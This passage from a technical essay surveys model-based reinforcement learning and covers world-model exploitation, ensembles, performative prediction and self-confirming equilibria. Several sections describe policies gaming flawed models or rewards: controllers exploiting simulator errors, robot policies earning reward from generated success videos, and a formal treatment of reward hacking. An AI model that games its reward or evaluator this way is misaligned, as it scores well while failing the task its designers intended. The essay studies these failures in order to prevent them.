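The controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures scored almost perfectly inside the model but did no better in the real game than random play, which averaged 210. The best entry on the public leaderboard scored 820.

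At a temperature of 0.10, the main problem was the model's lack of randomness rather than a trick the controller had found. The model was so close to deterministic that its monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Almost any policy would therefore have got a near-perfect score, so the controller had nothing to learn from training. With more randomness, the monsters fired again.

Randomness also protects against real exploitation. A trick like extinguishing a fireball works only if the model responds in a particular way, so it fails when the response varies. The policies that still score well can handle many different responses, which are more likely to include the real game's. But too much randomness makes survival a matter of luck. At a temperature of 1.30, the controller learned a more cautious strategy, with a lower average score and much less variation between games.

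Ha and Schmidhuber had to use real games to choose a temperature of 1.15, because the temperature that produced the highest scores in the model produced the lowest scores in the real game.

### Training on several models at once

A higher temperature adds randomness everywhere, including where the model is accurate. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that adds it mainly where the model is poor. The method trains several networks on the same data, each with different random initial weights and a different data order. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere. At each imagined step, the program picks one network at random to predict the next state. Policy training stops when fewer than about 70% of the networks predict that the policy is still improving. The agent then collects new data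 and refits all the networks.

Kurutach and colleagues also ran their method with a single network and saw the policy exploit the model's errors on a simulated swimmer, where the predicted return rose during each round of policy training while the real return fell. Performance improved as they went from one network to 5, 10 and 20, most clearly for the half cheetah and the four-legged ant, whose movements are harder to model. The full method performed as well as methods that learn without a model while using about a hundredth of the real data.

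The random choice of network mattered. When the researchers averaged the networks' predictions instead, the half cheetah's performance declined late in training. Averaging does reduce errors. The mean of five independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.45, so the best of 1,000 worthless plans would look worth 1.4 instead of 3.2. But the averaged model is still one fixed model that the policy can learn to exploit, and averaging hides the disagreement between the networks. Picking a network at random turns that disagreement into noise, which makes an unfamiliar plan's result unpredictable and usually less attractive.

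An ensemble can't remove errors that all its members share. Networks with the same design and training data probably share quite a few, for the reason Bastani and colleagues give.

### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, asked whether a model could be accurate enough to rule exploitation out. Their definition ignores the size of the model's errors and considers only how the model ranks policies. Let J(π) be the true value of policy π and Ĵ(π) its value in the model. The model is exploitable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π' such that

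J(π) > J(π')  and  Ĵ(π') > Ĵ(π)

A planner can't exploit a model that overestimates every route's travel time by ten minutes, because the model still ranks the routes correctly.

Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set. This means that the set includes at least one policy together with every policy that results from slightly changing its action probabilities. The set of all randomised policies qualifies, while a list of 50 fixed timetables does not. On such a set, a model either ranks every pair of policies exactly as reality does or reverses at least one pair. (The theorem leaves out the trivial case in which all policies have the same value, in the model or in reality.)

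The proof uses small changes to a policy. Suppose that sending one more percentage point of trips down the narrow lane really saves the courier company 3 minutes a day, and starting one more point of trips early saves 1 minute. The model swaps these two figures, so it still correctly predicts that both changes help. But a new policy with one more point of lane trips and two fewer points of early starts saves 1 minute a day in reality and loses 5 in the model, so the model ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order.

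A reversal like this exists if the model misjudges the relative value of small policy changes at even one policy in the open set. Otherwise, the model gets these trade-offs right throughout the open set. Because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, trade-offs that are correct throughout one small region are correct for all policies, so the model ranks every pair of policies correctly.

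The theorem also covers the set of all policies whose value is within some small distance of the best possible, so considering only good policies doesn't rule out reversals. But a reversal within that set can't lose much value, because every policy in it is nearly optimal.

The theorem is slightly weaker than the paper's title suggests. A model that doesn't rank all policies in their true order must, by definition, be wrong about some pair. The theorem adds that the model must reverse the order of at least one pair, rather than only making errors that involve ties. Some imperfect models still rank a limited family of policies correctly. In one of the paper's small examples, the model mixes the true transition probabilities with 30% pure chance and still correctly ranks all policies that take the first action with the same probability in every state.

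### The relation to reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward a designer wrote down but badly on the one the designer intended. Joar Skalse and colleagues formally defined it in 2022 as a case where two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Bhamidipaty and colleagues defined model exploitation in the same way, with two transition models in place of the two reward functions. Their theorem covers both cases, and Skalse's main impossibility result follows from it.

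Reward hacking is not equivalent to exploiting errors in a transition model. Suppose the designer wants the agent to take action 1, but the written reward is higher for action 2. A faulty transition model could not cause this reversal, because neither the intended reward nor the written one depends on where the actions lead.

In the other direction, Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that for every case of model exploitation there is a false reward that would reverse the ranking of the same two policies. This result is not very informative, because their construction works for any two policies with different true values, whether or not a model ever ranked them wrongly. The shared theorem is the more useful connection.

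Skalse's team showed that, for a finite set of policies, a designer can always find a different reward that doesn't reverse the ranking of any two policies. There is no such guarantee for transition models. In the counterexample, whatever the environment does, one policy earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing, and one earns something in between. Every model therefore ranks the three correctly, so the missing guarantee does no harm in this case. Nobody yet knows the general conditions under which a finite set is safe.

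### How far ahead a planner can safely look

Since tiny reversals hardly matter, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a version with a tolerance ε. It counts a reversal only if the two policies differ by more than ε in reality and by more than ε, in the opposite direction, in the model. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. There are then no reversals above the tolerance as long as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

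H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The proof uses Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma, which bounds the error in the model's value estimate for any one policy. A reversal above the tolerance requires the errors on the two policies to add up to more than 2ε, so it can't happen if each error is at most ε.

With a tolerance of 1, the most an agent can earn in one step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A maximum error δ of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Planning about ten times further ahead therefore requires a maximum error a hundred times smaller.

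The rule is this strict partly because the tolerance stays at 1 while the possible return grows from 11 to 101. If the designer accepts reversals of up to 10% of the largest possible return, the same formula gives a safe horizon of about 12 steps at an error of 0.01 and about 1,100 at 0.0001. The horizon then grows roughly in inverse proportion to the model's error.

No formula using only ε and δ can give a tighter limit, because a two-state example in which the model swaps the effects of the agent's two actions reaches this one exactly. Most errors are less extreme. Bhamidipaty and colleagues searched random three-state problems for exploitable models and present two examples, both with an effective horizon of 10. The largest reversals within a simple family of policies were 0.66 and 4.35, compared with theoretical limits of 8.79 and 8.52.

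The results apply only when there are finitely many states and actions and the agent sees the full state. A robot with a camera meets neither condition. As with the simulation lemma, engineers can't determine the maximum error δ from logged data.

The definition also doesn't account for search, so a reversed pair may consist of two mediocre policies that no planner would ever choose between. A reversal does harm only if it involves the policy the optimiser ends up with, which depends on how the optimiser searches and where it starts. The theorem shows that we can't expect a realistic model to be free of reversals, but we need experiments to find out how often planners encounter them.

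### Robots that practise inside video models

Some engineers now train robots inside a video generator, which predicts what the robot's camera would see after each movement. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator that takes recent frames and eight planned actions and produces the next eight frames. A separate reward model then classifies whether the generated frames show the robot completing its task. The policy can exploit this setup because it earns its reward whenever the generated video shows success, even if the real movement would fail.

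Chen and colleagues trained another network to detect unreliable video. They had the generator predict recorded episodes, then scored each clip on its picture quality and on how far its content, depth and motion departed from the real footage. The network learned to estimate this score without seeing the real footage. During policy training, they multiplied the reward by 1 − αH, where H is the estimated unreliability and α sets the strength of the penalty.

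Sharp pictures did not indicate a correct prediction. People labelled 50 clips as sound or faulty, and when a faulty clip was compared with a sound one, the detector scored the faulty clip worse 94% of the time. A score based on picture quality alone did so only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

On three groups of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, this training raised the average success rate from 48.7% to 63.7%. The best competing method, which also trained in a fixed video model, reached 60.9%. On a real robot, success on two tasks rose from 67.5% to 80%, a difference of only five successes in 40 attempts. Chen and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

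Removing the detector gives a better idea of how much the policy exploited the model. On the object tasks, the policy trained without it succeeded 54.2% of the time after 120 training steps but only 49.6% after 200, as we would expect if it had begun to exploit the model. On the spatial and goal tasks, the policy without the detector kept improving to the end. After 200 steps, success rates with the detector were 8.0 percentage points higher on the spatial tasks and 2.6 higher on the object tasks, but 2.4 lower on the goal tasks. With a stronger penalty, the success rate on the goal tasks was 2.2 points higher than without the detector. However, choosing the penalty by the success rate it produces is another way of picking the best of several noisy estimates.

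### A planner that its model did not mislead

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) tested a planner that seems especially likely to exploit its model's errors. The planner takes a few action sequences proposed by a learned policy, then adjusts the actions in the direction that raises the predicted return fastest. Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns on one task, swinging a two-part pendulum upright, with three training runs and ten test episodes for each, and found a small gap. They suggest the gap was small because the planner looked only a short way ahead and corrected its mistakes by replanning at every step.

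Another likely reason is that it searched very little. The tested version considers five candidate sequences of 15 steps and adjusts each once, which takes 75 model predictions per decision. Two older planners in the same comparison use 120,000. If five plans have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best looks only 1.2 better than it is. The five plans here all stay close to what the policy proposed, so their errors are probably strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the overestimate falls to about 0.4.

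This is evidence against exploitation, because an exploited model would have predicted high returns that the agent didn't get. But it comes from a single task on which the agent did poorly, scoring about 147 out of a possible 1,000. Spieler and Behnke don't claim models for other tasks are equally accurate. Another version of their planner looks only three steps ahead, and lengthening that horizon or adding rounds of adjustment sometimes lowered the real score. They suspect the model was inaccurate beyond the horizon it was trained on.

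## When other agents respond to the new policy

The Lucas critique applies in its strict sense when the environment contains people or programs whose behavior depends on the planner's policy. A new policy can then change the environment's true dynamics, whereas hidden causes, extrapolation and optimisation leave them unchanged.

### What changes when the planner changes

Suppose the courier company's narrow lane has room for only one vehicle, and the vans have priority over oncoming cars. A motorist who pushes in saves 10 seconds if the van gives way. If it doesn't, the two meet nose to nose and the motorist loses 40 seconds reversing out. When vans give way with probability q, pushing in pays if

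10q > 40(1 − q)

which means q > 0.8. The old drivers gave way 60% of the time, so motorists learned to wait, and they pushed in at only 2% of the logged meetings.

Giving way delays the van by 15 seconds and a stand-off delays it by 30, so the old habit caused an average delay of 0.42 seconds per meeting. A model that treats the share of motorists who push in as fixed at 2% predicts that always giving way would cut this to 0.3 seconds. But once motorists learn that the van always gives way, they all push in, and each meeting delays the van by 15 seconds.

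Write b for the other agents' actions. The transition that the planner faces is then

p_π(s'|s,a) = Σ_b p(s'|s,a,b) ρ_π(b|s)

The factor p(s'|s,a,b) describes what follows from everyone's actions together, such as how long a stand-off lasts, and it is the same under every policy. The factor ρ_π(b|s) describes how the others act when they are used to a planner that follows π. The log only shows ρ_β, the motorists' response to the old drivers. In the ice example, the road never changed and the log recorded it selectively, but here people act differently in the same state when the policy they are used to changes.

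Other agents don't always cause this problem. If the traffic doesn't depend on the vans, the logged average is correct under any policy, even when the planner lacks information about whether a car is coming.

A motorist who meets a van may also react by a fixed rule, such as braking whenever the van is already in the lane. The van's position is part of the state s, so ρ remains the same function of s whatever the planner does. A richer model that includes both vehicles' positions and speeds can learn this reaction if the log contains enough such meetings.

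The motorists who start pushing in have changed their rule, and a model can't predict that change from more detail about positions and speeds. Engineers could add the motorists' beliefs about the vans to the state, but a log from one settled set of drivers contains almost no variation in those beliefs. The engineers need logs from several different planners, or a theory of how motorists decide, like the 80% threshold. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) makes the same point about economies with forward-looking agents. The same difficulty arises when language models are used to predict rivals in the game Diplomacy or traders in a market.

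The theory also has to cover how people learn. If vans gave way 60% of the time, a motorist would see six in a row give way only about 5% of the time, so he would soon notice if the fleet switched to always giving way. If the new rate were only 65%, he would need almost 400 meetings before the difference reached two standard errors. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) notes that this kind of slow learning is part of the case for Leeper and Zha's modest interventions.

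For larger changes, some modellers simulate how the agents learn. In *ADAGE* (2025), simulated agents learn to adapt their behavior to their environment, while an outer layer of the program searches for a better policy. The accuracy of this method depends on its assumptions about how the agents learn and what they want.

### Predicting other drivers from the planner's own future

Self-driving cars have to predict the behavior of people who react to them. Many systems forecast other cars' movements from their past movements alone, so the forecast is the same whatever the self-driving car plans to do. A planner that uses such a forecast may wait forever to merge because it can't account for other drivers making room.

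Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, trained a network that can take one car's future path as an input. A planner can use it to predict what other cars will do if it follows a given plan. The training data covered 19 million scenarios from 18 years' worth of continuous driving. The network predicted the next 15 seconds from two seconds of history. In 95% of the training examples, its input also included the path that one randomly chosen car actually took.

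Giving the model one car's future reduced the average error in another car's predicted position by about 10% across more than 8 million pairs. But this doesn't show that one car caused the other's movement. When the researchers used the model to find pairs that interact strongly, one pair turned out to be slowing down side by side for the same traffic light. They acknowledge that the model can't distinguish correlation from causation, and suggest checking whether a plan is likely before relying on its prediction. That check guards against unusual plans, but the model can also be wrong about ordinary ones.

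### Observing a plan and carrying it out

*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) argues that such models make planners overconfident that others will yield. Suppose a car wants to enter a roundabout, and the driver already in it yields 70% of the time, whatever the entering car does. Human drivers watch before they commit, so they complete a fast entry in 90% of the cases where the other driver yields and in 1% of the cases where he doesn't. Among the logged fast entries, the other driver therefore yielded 99.5% of the time. If a planner enters without watching, he will still yield only 70% of the time.

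The mathematics resembles the ice problem. Let rₜ and hₜ be the states of the robot car and the human car at step t. Up to a constant, the probability of the human's path given the robot's whole path is

Πₜ p(hₜ₊₁|hₜ,rₜ) p(rₜ₊₁|hₜ,rₜ)

but if the robot follows its path regardless, the probability is only

Πₜ p(hₜ₊₁|hₜ,rₜ)

The extra factor in the first expression is the behaviour policy of whoever drove the robot's car in the log. It gives more weight to human paths that would have led that driver to continue. In effect, the model assumes that the human knows the robot's plan in advance. An earlier method, from *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), made this assumption explicitly.

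Tang and colleagues simulated two cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human car travelled at 8 metres per second, and the robot accelerated hard from 5. The conditional prediction was that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. When the robot carried out the plan in simulation, the human sometimes failed to yield, and braked much later than predicted when he did. The simulated human follows the same fixed rule throughout, so this is a confounding error rather than a strict Lucas case, and a planner can make it even if other agents never learn its habits.

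A test for the error in a real system relied on the fact that drivers can't react to something that hasn't happened yet. It split the robot car's next six seconds of motion into three equal parts and measured how much each part helped a predictor called Trajectron++ forecast the first two seconds of other cars' motion. The last four seconds should contribute nothing, but they accounted for almost 40% of the average improvement in position error. The contributions varied greatly from scene to scene.

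Blocking the faulty input removed this contribution and left the position errors almost the same. But the faulty version increased the probability given to the true path, by a measure that improved 13% over a model that saw no plan, while the corrected version improved it by only 5%. The faulty version scores better on the logged data because the drivers in the log really were reacting to each other. Tang and colleagues did not measure how often this would cause an accident, and they expect the effect to show only in the small share of traffic that is highly interactive.

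One remedy is to train a model of all the cars together, then force the robot's car to follow its plan while the others respond step by step. *INTERACT* (2026) adapts an existing traffic model, SMART, without retraining it, to predict responses to a planned path. This works because SMART generates movements one step at a time. Modeling responses this way doesn't supply missing data, however. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that feeding an action into a model does not by itself reveal how the world would respond to an action nobody took.

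### Simulated traffic that reacts

The simplest traffic simulators replay a log, so their cars will drive into a vehicle that departs from its recorded path. Other simulators give each car a hand-written rule for following the car ahead, and newer ones use learned models. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the hand-written rules in a popular benchmark with a learned model that updates every car ten times a second.

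Training with reactive traffic seems to help slightly. *SimScale* (2025) reports that one planner's driving score rose from 43.7 to 44.4 when the simulated traffic could react, and from 45.6 to 46.7 with a different image network, even though the reactive training set was slightly smaller.

Many benchmarks let the simulator control every car and then compare the result with the log. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead made the autonomous car depart from the log, for example by turning another way, changing lanes or stopping. They used a planner to propose paths, kept those that would put pressure on nearby cars, and checked the results by hand, which left 2,636 scenarios. Replaying the other cars' recorded movements caused a collision in 83% of them.

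The table gives the average number of cars per scenario that hit the autonomous car and were at fault:

| Simulator | Autonomous car follows a new path | Simulator controls every car |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.983 | – |
| CTG | 0.620 | 0.253 |
| MTR | 0.146 | 0.078 |
| SMART | 0.142 | 0.013 |

The learned models clearly do react, but SMART's cars caused 11 times as many collisions when SMART no longer controlled the autonomous car. Part of this increase comes from choosing paths that create conflict. Zhang and colleagues also explain that when a simulator controls every car, the autonomous car is certain to follow the simulator's plan, so the simulator can move the other cars out of its way. Similarity to the recorded paths was a poor guide to how well a model reacted. CTG stayed closer to those paths than MTR but caused four times as many collisions in the new scenarios.

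This benchmark scores simulated traffic on avoiding collisions, without measuring whether it reacts as human drivers would. A simulator whose drivers yield more often than real ones could therefore score very well, and a planner trained in it would learn to cut in front of other cars.

### Do human drivers learn the planner's rule?

All these simulators learn one fixed way of reacting. If people treat autonomous cars differently once they know how these cars behave, data about human drivers will mislead the planner even if the simulator reproduces that data perfectly.

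Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used recordings made by Waymo's self-driving cars to compare how closely human drivers cut in front of the Waymo car and in front of other human drivers. They found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car, with a median gap of 7.6 metres, and 3,172 in front of other human drivers, with a median gap of 9.6 metres. A similar difference remained when they compared only cases with similar speeds.

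Some drivers may be exploiting a car they know will brake, and others may have correctly learned that a smaller gap is safe in front of it. Both would be changes of rule in Lucas's sense. However, the Waymo car also leaves more space ahead of itself, which may affect which gaps people use, and Alhuraish and colleagues say their data can't separate this effect from drivers' intentions. The smallest gaps, under 5 metres, were less common in front of the Waymo car (9% against 14%), which exploitation alone wouldn't explain.

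One recommendation is that autonomous cars keep at least 2 metres of extra buffer. But that would also be a new policy, and other drivers may respond by cutting in even more.

A driving simulator allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can set the autonomous car's behavior. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear rules that relate a human's acceleration to the states of both vehicles. The human responses differed significantly depending on whether the autonomous car yielded, refused to yield or responded to the human. This suggests that people adopt different rules for different cars, but a single nonlinear rule could also produce different linear fits if each kind of car led people into different situations.

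Companies change their planners' rules. For example, Waymo reprogrammed its cars to be "confidently assertive", according to an interview in KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). Recordings made before such a change show how people treated a more timid car.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a machine learning theory of models that influence the outcomes they predict. It represents the response with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate and so make default more likely.

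The map plays the same role as Lucas's θ(λ), but it also covers cases where nobody adapts. Perdomo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning fits the framework, because a new policy changes which states the agent visits and which actions it takes, even in an empty maze.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces:

θ_S minimises E[loss(z; θ)] with z drawn from D(θ_S)

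It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that *it* would produce:

θ_O minimises E[loss(z; θ)] with z drawn from D(θ)

In their example, a feature x is +1 or −1 and the model predicts that an event will happen with probability 1/2 + θx. The true probability is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)x, so when ε is positive, a higher forecast makes the event more likely. If μ and ε are both 0.2, a model fitted before deployment has θ = 0.2 and predicts 70% when x is +1, but once it is in use the true probability is 74%. Repeated refitting gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to 0.25, where the forecast and the true probability are both 75%.

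The optimal value is θ = 1/3. This model predicts 83% when the true probability is 77%, yet its average squared error is 0.183, lower than the stable model's 0.188. Its exaggerated forecasts make the outcomes less evenly balanced and therefore easier to predict.

In the narrow lane, the gap between stable and optimal is much larger. After the vans start giving way every time, the company refits its model and correctly learns that every motorist pushes in. Against such motorists, a van loses 15 seconds by giving way and 30 by standing firm, so the planner keeps giving way. The arrangement is stable and the model is accurate. But if the vans gave way 79% of the time, motorists would go back to waiting, and the vans would lose about 0.36 seconds on average. To find this policy, the planner has to predict how motorists would respond to a rule it isn't using. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg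 game, in which one side commits to a rule and the other then responds.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that finding an optimal model is usually much harder than finding a stable one, because it requires exploring the whole distribution map. They add that the basic theory assumes a population responds to each model as if it were the first, whereas real motorists would probably take some time to forget that the vans used to always give way.

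### When repeated refitting settles

Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation app used by people leaving a concert. Suppose a country lane takes 10 minutes when empty and 30 when everyone uses it, and half the drivers choose it when the app predicts 20 minutes. Each extra minute in the forecast puts off another 3% of drivers, which shortens the true time by 0.6 minutes. If the app refits to the latest time each night, a first forecast of 10 minutes is followed by 26, 16.4 and 22.2, and the forecasts converge on 20. If each extra minute puts off 6% of drivers instead, the swings grow until the lane is empty one night and full the next.

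Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, meaning how far the data distribution can shift per unit change in the parameters. The shift is the average distance probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data or the parameters, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss in the parameters.

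The proof compares two models whose parameters differ by Δ. Their data differ by at most εΔ, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεΔ. With curvature of at least γ, their best fits then differ by at most (εβ/γ)Δ. If εβ/γ is below one, each round of refitting brings the two models closer together. For squared error in the concert example, γ and β are both 2, so the limit is ε = 1. The two versions have ε values of 0.6 and 1.2, one below the limit and one above it.

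Refitting can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing. Stable and optimal models are also close together when ε is small and γ is large, provided the loss doesn't change too quickly with the data.

Perdomo and colleagues tested refitting on credit records from 18,357 people. They simulated applicants who adjust three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower the risk predicted by the bank's current model. Refitting settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to adjust, and failed to settle when they were very easy to adjust. The guarantee covered only the weakest response they tried, but refitting also settled under some stronger ones. The records were real but the applicants' responses were assumed, so the experiment tests the theory of refitting, not how borrowers behave.

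*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) later loosened the conditions with a stability result for random mixtures of models that holds for any distribution map. But a stable mixture isn't necessarily good, for the same reason as in the lane example.

Refitting the model also relies on a sample of people who may respond to its predictions differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study a worst case in which the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. They prove limits on the resulting error and find that the more a model changes the world, the less it can learn from it.

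*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes testing whether predictions affect outcomes by assigning a prediction of 0 or 1 to each case by coin flip and comparing the outcomes of the two groups. This works when people respond to the individual prediction, as a borrower does to an interest rate. It would fail in the narrow lane, because if a coin decided whether the van gave way at each meeting, motorists would learn that vans give way half the time. The company would have to use different rules in different lanes and keep each rule in place long enough for the local motorists to learn it.

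## What refitting on the new policy's data repairs

An agent that can keep acting in the real world can correct a misleading model by running the planning policy, adding the results to the dataset, refitting the model and planning again. If the courier company refits on the planner's own trips, where hidden ice can't influence the choice of route, the fast route's estimated success falls from 88.5% to 62.5%. The planner then switches to the slow route, which succeeds 80% of the time.

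The loop of refitting the model and updating the policy can also converge to a poor policy, with a model that fits all the data that policy collects.

### An algorithm with a guarantee

Control engineers have long alternated between fitting a model and testing the resulting controller. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this habit into an algorithm. It needs an exploration distribution ν, which is a fixed source of states and actions to try, such as an expert's demonstrations. Each round has three steps:

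1. Plan with the current model to get a policy πₙ.
2. Collect new transitions, half by running πₙ and half by sampling from ν.
3. Add them to all the earlier data and refit the model.

To see what the repetition adds, consider an engineer who samples from ν, fits the model once and plans once. Let J(π) be the true expected cost of policy π, so lower is better. Let ε be the model's average error on the training data, found by adding up the absolute differences in next-state probabilities, as in the simulation lemma. Ross and Bagnell prove that the planned policy π̂ satisfies, for every other policy π',

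J(π̂) ≤ J(π') + ½ [c(π̂) + c(π')] H ε

plus a term for any failure to find the best plan in the model. H is γ/(1−γ)² times the range of one-step costs. The factor c(π) is the largest value of d^π(s,a)/ν(s,a), so it measures how heavily π relies on states and actions that are rare in the exploration data. In the earlier example, the narrow lane made up a thousandth of the logged steps and half of the planner's steps, so c(π̂) is at least 500. If the planner uses a road that the logs never include, c(π̂) is infinite.

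With repetition, the best policy found over all the rounds satisfies

J(best πₙ) ≤ J(π') + c(π') H ε̄

again plus a planning term. Here ε̄ is each model's error on the data collected with it, averaged over the rounds. The factor c(π̂) has gone because half of each round's data come from the current policy, so the average error that this policy meets is at most twice the average error on that round's data. In the example, the lane would make up a quarter of the new data instead of a thousandth.

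Each model in this loop is always tested on data that its own policy produced after the model was fit. The average error ε̄ still falls, because the data a model predicts badly are added to the training set for the next fit. For many common kinds of model, ε̄ approaches the error of the single model in the class that best fits the data from all rounds.

So either the algorithm finds a good policy, or no model in the class fits the pooled data well, which engineers can detect from the training error. After a single fit, however, the training error can be low even when the policy is terrible.

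The straight line fitted to payoffs of a − a² is an example of the bad case. If ν covers the old actions, from 0 to 0.3, the planner again starts by picking 1, where the payoff is 0. The new data tilt the line downward, so the planner picks 0, where the payoff is also 0. After four rounds at 0, the line tilts upward again and the planner returns to 1. It keeps switching between the two and never earns anything, although every action in between has a positive payoff. But the line soon accounts for almost none of the variation in payoff, down from 99%, so the engineers can see that they need a different kind of curve.

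Even when a good model exists, the guarantee gives no useful bound for policies that rely on roads missing from the exploration data, because c(π') is infinite for them. The bound is also loose, because H grows with the square of the effective horizon, as in the original simulation lemma.

Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter whose state consists of 21 numbers. They tried three exploration distributions: small random variations around the desired path, an expert controller, and the same expert with noise added to its controls. In each of two hovering tasks, fitting the model once produced a good controller with only one of the three distributions. Refitting repeatedly eventually worked with all three, and the resulting controllers hovered better than the expert.

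They also ran an older method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which uses the expert's data in the first round and only its own policies' data after that. It improved for a while and then stopped improving. As the pool grows, the expert's share shrinks, so the model can fit the current policies' data well but the expert's data poorly. This is why the newer algorithm keeps exploration at half of the data in every round.

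### Why underrated actions stay underrated

Suppose the courier company's usual route succeeds 80% of the time, and the model estimates from ten trips that a new route succeeds 90% of the time, when the true rate is 70%. The planner takes the new route. After about ten more trips, the estimate falls to 80%, and the planner soon returns to the usual route. By then, about one more parcel has arrived late than would have on the usual route.

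Now suppose the estimate is 70% and the truth is 90%. The planner never takes the new route, so no new data on it arrive, and refitting every night leaves the estimate at 70%. The company loses one parcel in ten for as long as it uses the planner.

This can happen even when the initial estimate is unbiased. If the company tries a 90% route five times, there is an 8% chance that three or fewer trips succeed, and the planner then drops the route for good. A bad route with a lucky start gets more trips, and its estimate comes down. After many rounds, the large errors that remain are therefore mostly underestimates. By then the model can be almost perfect on the planner's own trips, so a low error on those trips isn't evidence that the planner has found the best route. Two of Sutton's three maze agents got stuck this way and never found the new shortcut.

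Refitting is well suited to model exploitation, because a planner that chooses overrated plans also collects the data that correct them. The correction can take many trials, though. In the earlier example of a familiar route worth 1 and 1,000 unfamiliar routes worth 0, the model rates about 160 of the unfamiliar routes above the familiar one. If their errors are independent, the planner has to try all 160 before it settles on the familiar route. But similar routes usually have correlated errors, so one trial may correct several estimates.

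Exploration can correct the estimate for an underrated route. If the planner sends 5% of its trips down the 90% route regardless of the estimate, the average passes 80% after roughly 200 trips in all. But with thousands of candidate roads, random exploration would give each one too few trips, so the choice of ν matters a lot.

### Models that their own data confirm

Game theorists call a resting point like this a self-confirming equilibrium, meaning that each player's beliefs are correct about what happens in play but may be wrong about what would happen otherwise. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, credits the idea to Pierpaolo Battigalli in 1987 and, independently, to Drew Fudenberg and David Levine in 1993. Formenti studies players who distrust their own models and proves that more informative feedback leaves fewer such equilibria.

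Thomas Sargent applied the idea in 1999 to a government that sets inflation using a fitted Phillips curve. In a simplified version that uses the curve from Lucas's example, each percentage point of *surprise* inflation raises output by 0.5%. The government wants output 4% above normal and zero inflation, and it minimises the sum of the squared deviations from these targets. It assumes that the fitted relationship between inflation and output will hold whatever inflation it chooses.

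If people expect no inflation, the government picks 1.6%. People come to expect that, the government refits its line to the latest data, and the new line lies lower. The government then picks 1.92%, then 1.984%, and settles at 2%. Output is back to normal on average, so the inflation brings no benefit. But the fitted line is now exactly right, with the correct slope and the correct intercept for an average inflation rate of 2%.

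Small random movements in inflation don't expose the mistake, because people can't foresee them and the data therefore keep fitting the slope of 0.5. To expose it, the government would have to hold average inflation at a different level until people expected that level. In the language of performative prediction, the model is stable but not optimal.

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) generalizes self-confirming equilibrium to agents whose whole class of models may be wrong. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal under its model, and its model is the one in its class that best fits the data the policy generates. If the behavior of agents who learn this way converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. When the class contains the true model, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a self-confirming equilibrium. If the data also rule out every other model in the class,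 it is a Nash equilibrium.

One example is an instructor who praises or criticises a student after a performance. The student's next performance is independent of the last one and of the instructor's comment. But the instructor doesn't know about regression to the mean and believes that, without a comment, the student would perform at the same level again. Criticism therefore seems to help, because poor performances are usually followed by better ones, and praise seems to do harm, because good performances are usually followed by worse ones.

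The instructor also dislikes giving an undeserved comment. Suppose the penalty for one is twice the performance's distance from the average, where performance has a standard deviation of 1. In equilibrium, the instructor criticises every performance less than about 0.88 above average, which is 81% of them, although the best policy is to criticise only the worse half. In the fitted model, criticism produces a gain of 0.33 and praise produces a loss of 1.43. This instructor uses both actions often, so the error doesn't come from a lack of data about either one, and more data would only make the wrong estimates more precise.

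Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, study the version for Markov decision processes. The policy π has to be optimal in the model p_θ, and θ has to minimise

Σ d^π(s,a) KL( p(·|s,a) ‖ p_θ(·|s,a) )

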